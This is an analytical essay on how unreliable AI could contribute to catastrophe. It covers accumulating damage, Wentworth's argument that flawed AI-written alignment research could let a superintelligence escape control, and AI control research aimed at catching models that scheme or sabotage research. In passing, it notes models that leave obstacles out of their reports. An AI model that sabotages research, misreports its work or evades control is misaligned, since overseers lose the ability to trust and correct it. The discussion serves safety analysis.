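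1. AI causes many separate problems, such as manipulation, security failures, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights.
2. These problems make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust what they read may ignore official advice during a cyberattack.
3. Institutions gradually lose their ability to absorb shocks.
4. Some further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

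Sienicki and Sienicki describe a catastrophe without a final shock, in which people hand more and more important decisions to AI systems and lose the ability to take them back. One expert in the Delphi study similarly feared that society might come to depend too heavily on millions of interacting agents to switch them off and find out what had gone wrong.

The early steps are plausible, and some of the problems on Kasirzadeh's list have already begun. The last step is the weakest, because societies repair damage as it occurs, so harm can continue for a very long time without building up to a collapse. Suppose AI does nine units of damage a year and people repair a fifth of all outstanding damage each year. The total will level off at 45 units, because people will then be repairing nine units a year. If the yearly damage rises to 11 units, the total will level off at 55.

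Accumulating damage becomes much more dangerous if it also weakens people's ability to repair it. Suppose the share of outstanding damage they repair starts at 20% a year and falls by one percentage point for every ten units outstanding. They can then repair at most ten units a year, when 100 units are outstanding.

| New damage each year | Repair rate stays at 20% | Repair rate falls as damage builds up |
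|---|---|---|
| 9 units | Levels off at 45 | Levels off at about 68 |
| 11 units | Levels off at 55 | Never levels off |

In the last column, a society can survive nine units of damage a year indefinitely, but not 11. People living through the early years would struggle to tell the two cases apart. The numbers are invented, though, and nobody has measured whether AI is damaging the ability of courts, newspapers or power companies to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience amounts to keeping the repair rate high, which would help whether or not Kasirzadeh is right.

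Much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario comes from AI that works. Surveillance can threaten people's rights because it is effective, and automation puts people out of work only if it is good enough to replace them. A model that helps a scammer succeed has done what its user wanted. Unreliability would contribute some of the harm, perhaps through errors in public services and faulty code, but making AI perfectly reliable might leave most of the scenario in place and could make parts of it worse.

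### Mistakes in safety research

Unreliable AI could also contribute to an existential outcome without damaging anything itself. John Wentworth, who does research on AI alignment, made this argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He expects companies to use fairly capable AI systems to work out how to make much more capable ones safe. The danger is that these systems will produce what he calls "slop", meaning work that looks right but isn't. The argument has four steps:

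1. A company asks its AI to solve the problem of aligning a superintelligent system.
2. The AI produces a solution with a mistake that neither it nor the company's researchers notice.
3. The company believes that the problem is solved and builds the superintelligence.
4. The solution fails, and people lose control.

The first AI in this story causes the disaster by making a mistake in an answer that somebody trusts, which it can do without bad goals or access to infrastructure. The mistake lets through a second system, which is the competent adversary of the classical argument. Marcus's worry and the classical one can therefore both come true in the same disaster. People who worry only about superintelligence therefore also have a reason to care about hallucinations in today's chatbots.

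Wentworth thinks this is a more likely path to disaster than an early AI deliberately sabotaging the research. His post criticises AI control research, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be scheming against their developers. He thinks it focuses on catching deliberate sabotage by early systems and does too little to address honest mistakes about later ones.

The argument depends on how well people can check the AI's work. Suppose half of the safety plans that an AI proposes would work. Reviewers approve 95% of the good plans, but they also approve 40% of the bad ones because the flaws are subtle. Of 200 plans, they would approve 95 good ones and 40 bad ones, so about 30% of the approved plans would fail. If reviewers approved only 5% of the bad plans, the failure rate would fall to 5%. Even that would be far too high if a company had only one chance to succeed.

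Checking an AI's work could be hard. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, false numbers became harder to spot once other agents had built on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models also sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports, so a reviewer wouldn't know to ask how a plan gets past them.

The best reply is that people can test much of safety research. If an AI claims to have invented a lie detector, researchers can train a model to lie and see whether the detector catches the lies. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental work like this from more conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. He suggests that AI could help with the experimental work first, and that the results could help people evaluate the rest. But, as in Yudkowsky's objection about lending someone ten dollars, an experiment on a model that people can control may not show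 what a superintelligent one would do.

Control researchers also have a fair answer to Wentworth's criticism of their work. A model that sabotages research could choose the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to find, so methods that catch sabotage should catch many honest mistakes too. Human researchers also produce plausible work that turns out to be wrong, and companies without AI assistants would still rely on them. The extra danger from AI is that it could produce so much work, so quickly, that nobody reads it properly.

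Wentworth describes the most convincing way an unreliable system could cause an existential catastrophe, but the argument depends on the classical one. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, or if superintelligence turns out to be easy to align, a mistaken safety plan might waste a lot of money without killing anyone.

### Errors that don't fight back

The standard reply is still that society usually recovers from errors, because nothing is actively obstructing the people who fix them. For example, the engineers who removed the faulty CrowdStrike update were not dealing with software designed to evade detection.

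Sienicki and Sienicki partly accept this. They list "superintelligence is required" as an objection to their analysis, and argue that less capable systems can also be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. But they treat severe harm and an existential outcome as different claims that need different evidence. A disaster becomes existential only if the initial failure spreads, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the others. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

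This seems the right standard, and no argument that relies on unreliability alone has yet met it. The reply about recovery has exceptions, though, even when the AI doesn't resist correction. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile launched because of a false alarm, and the country it hits will probably fire back. An error in a program can also help people who will resist attempts to recover, such as hackers or a hostile army.

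Recovery also depends on what still works after the error. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. PocketOS got its database back because Railway kept copies that the agent couldn't reach. A country whose hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same few models would have no comparable backup unless it had kept enough people and equipment to do the work without the models.
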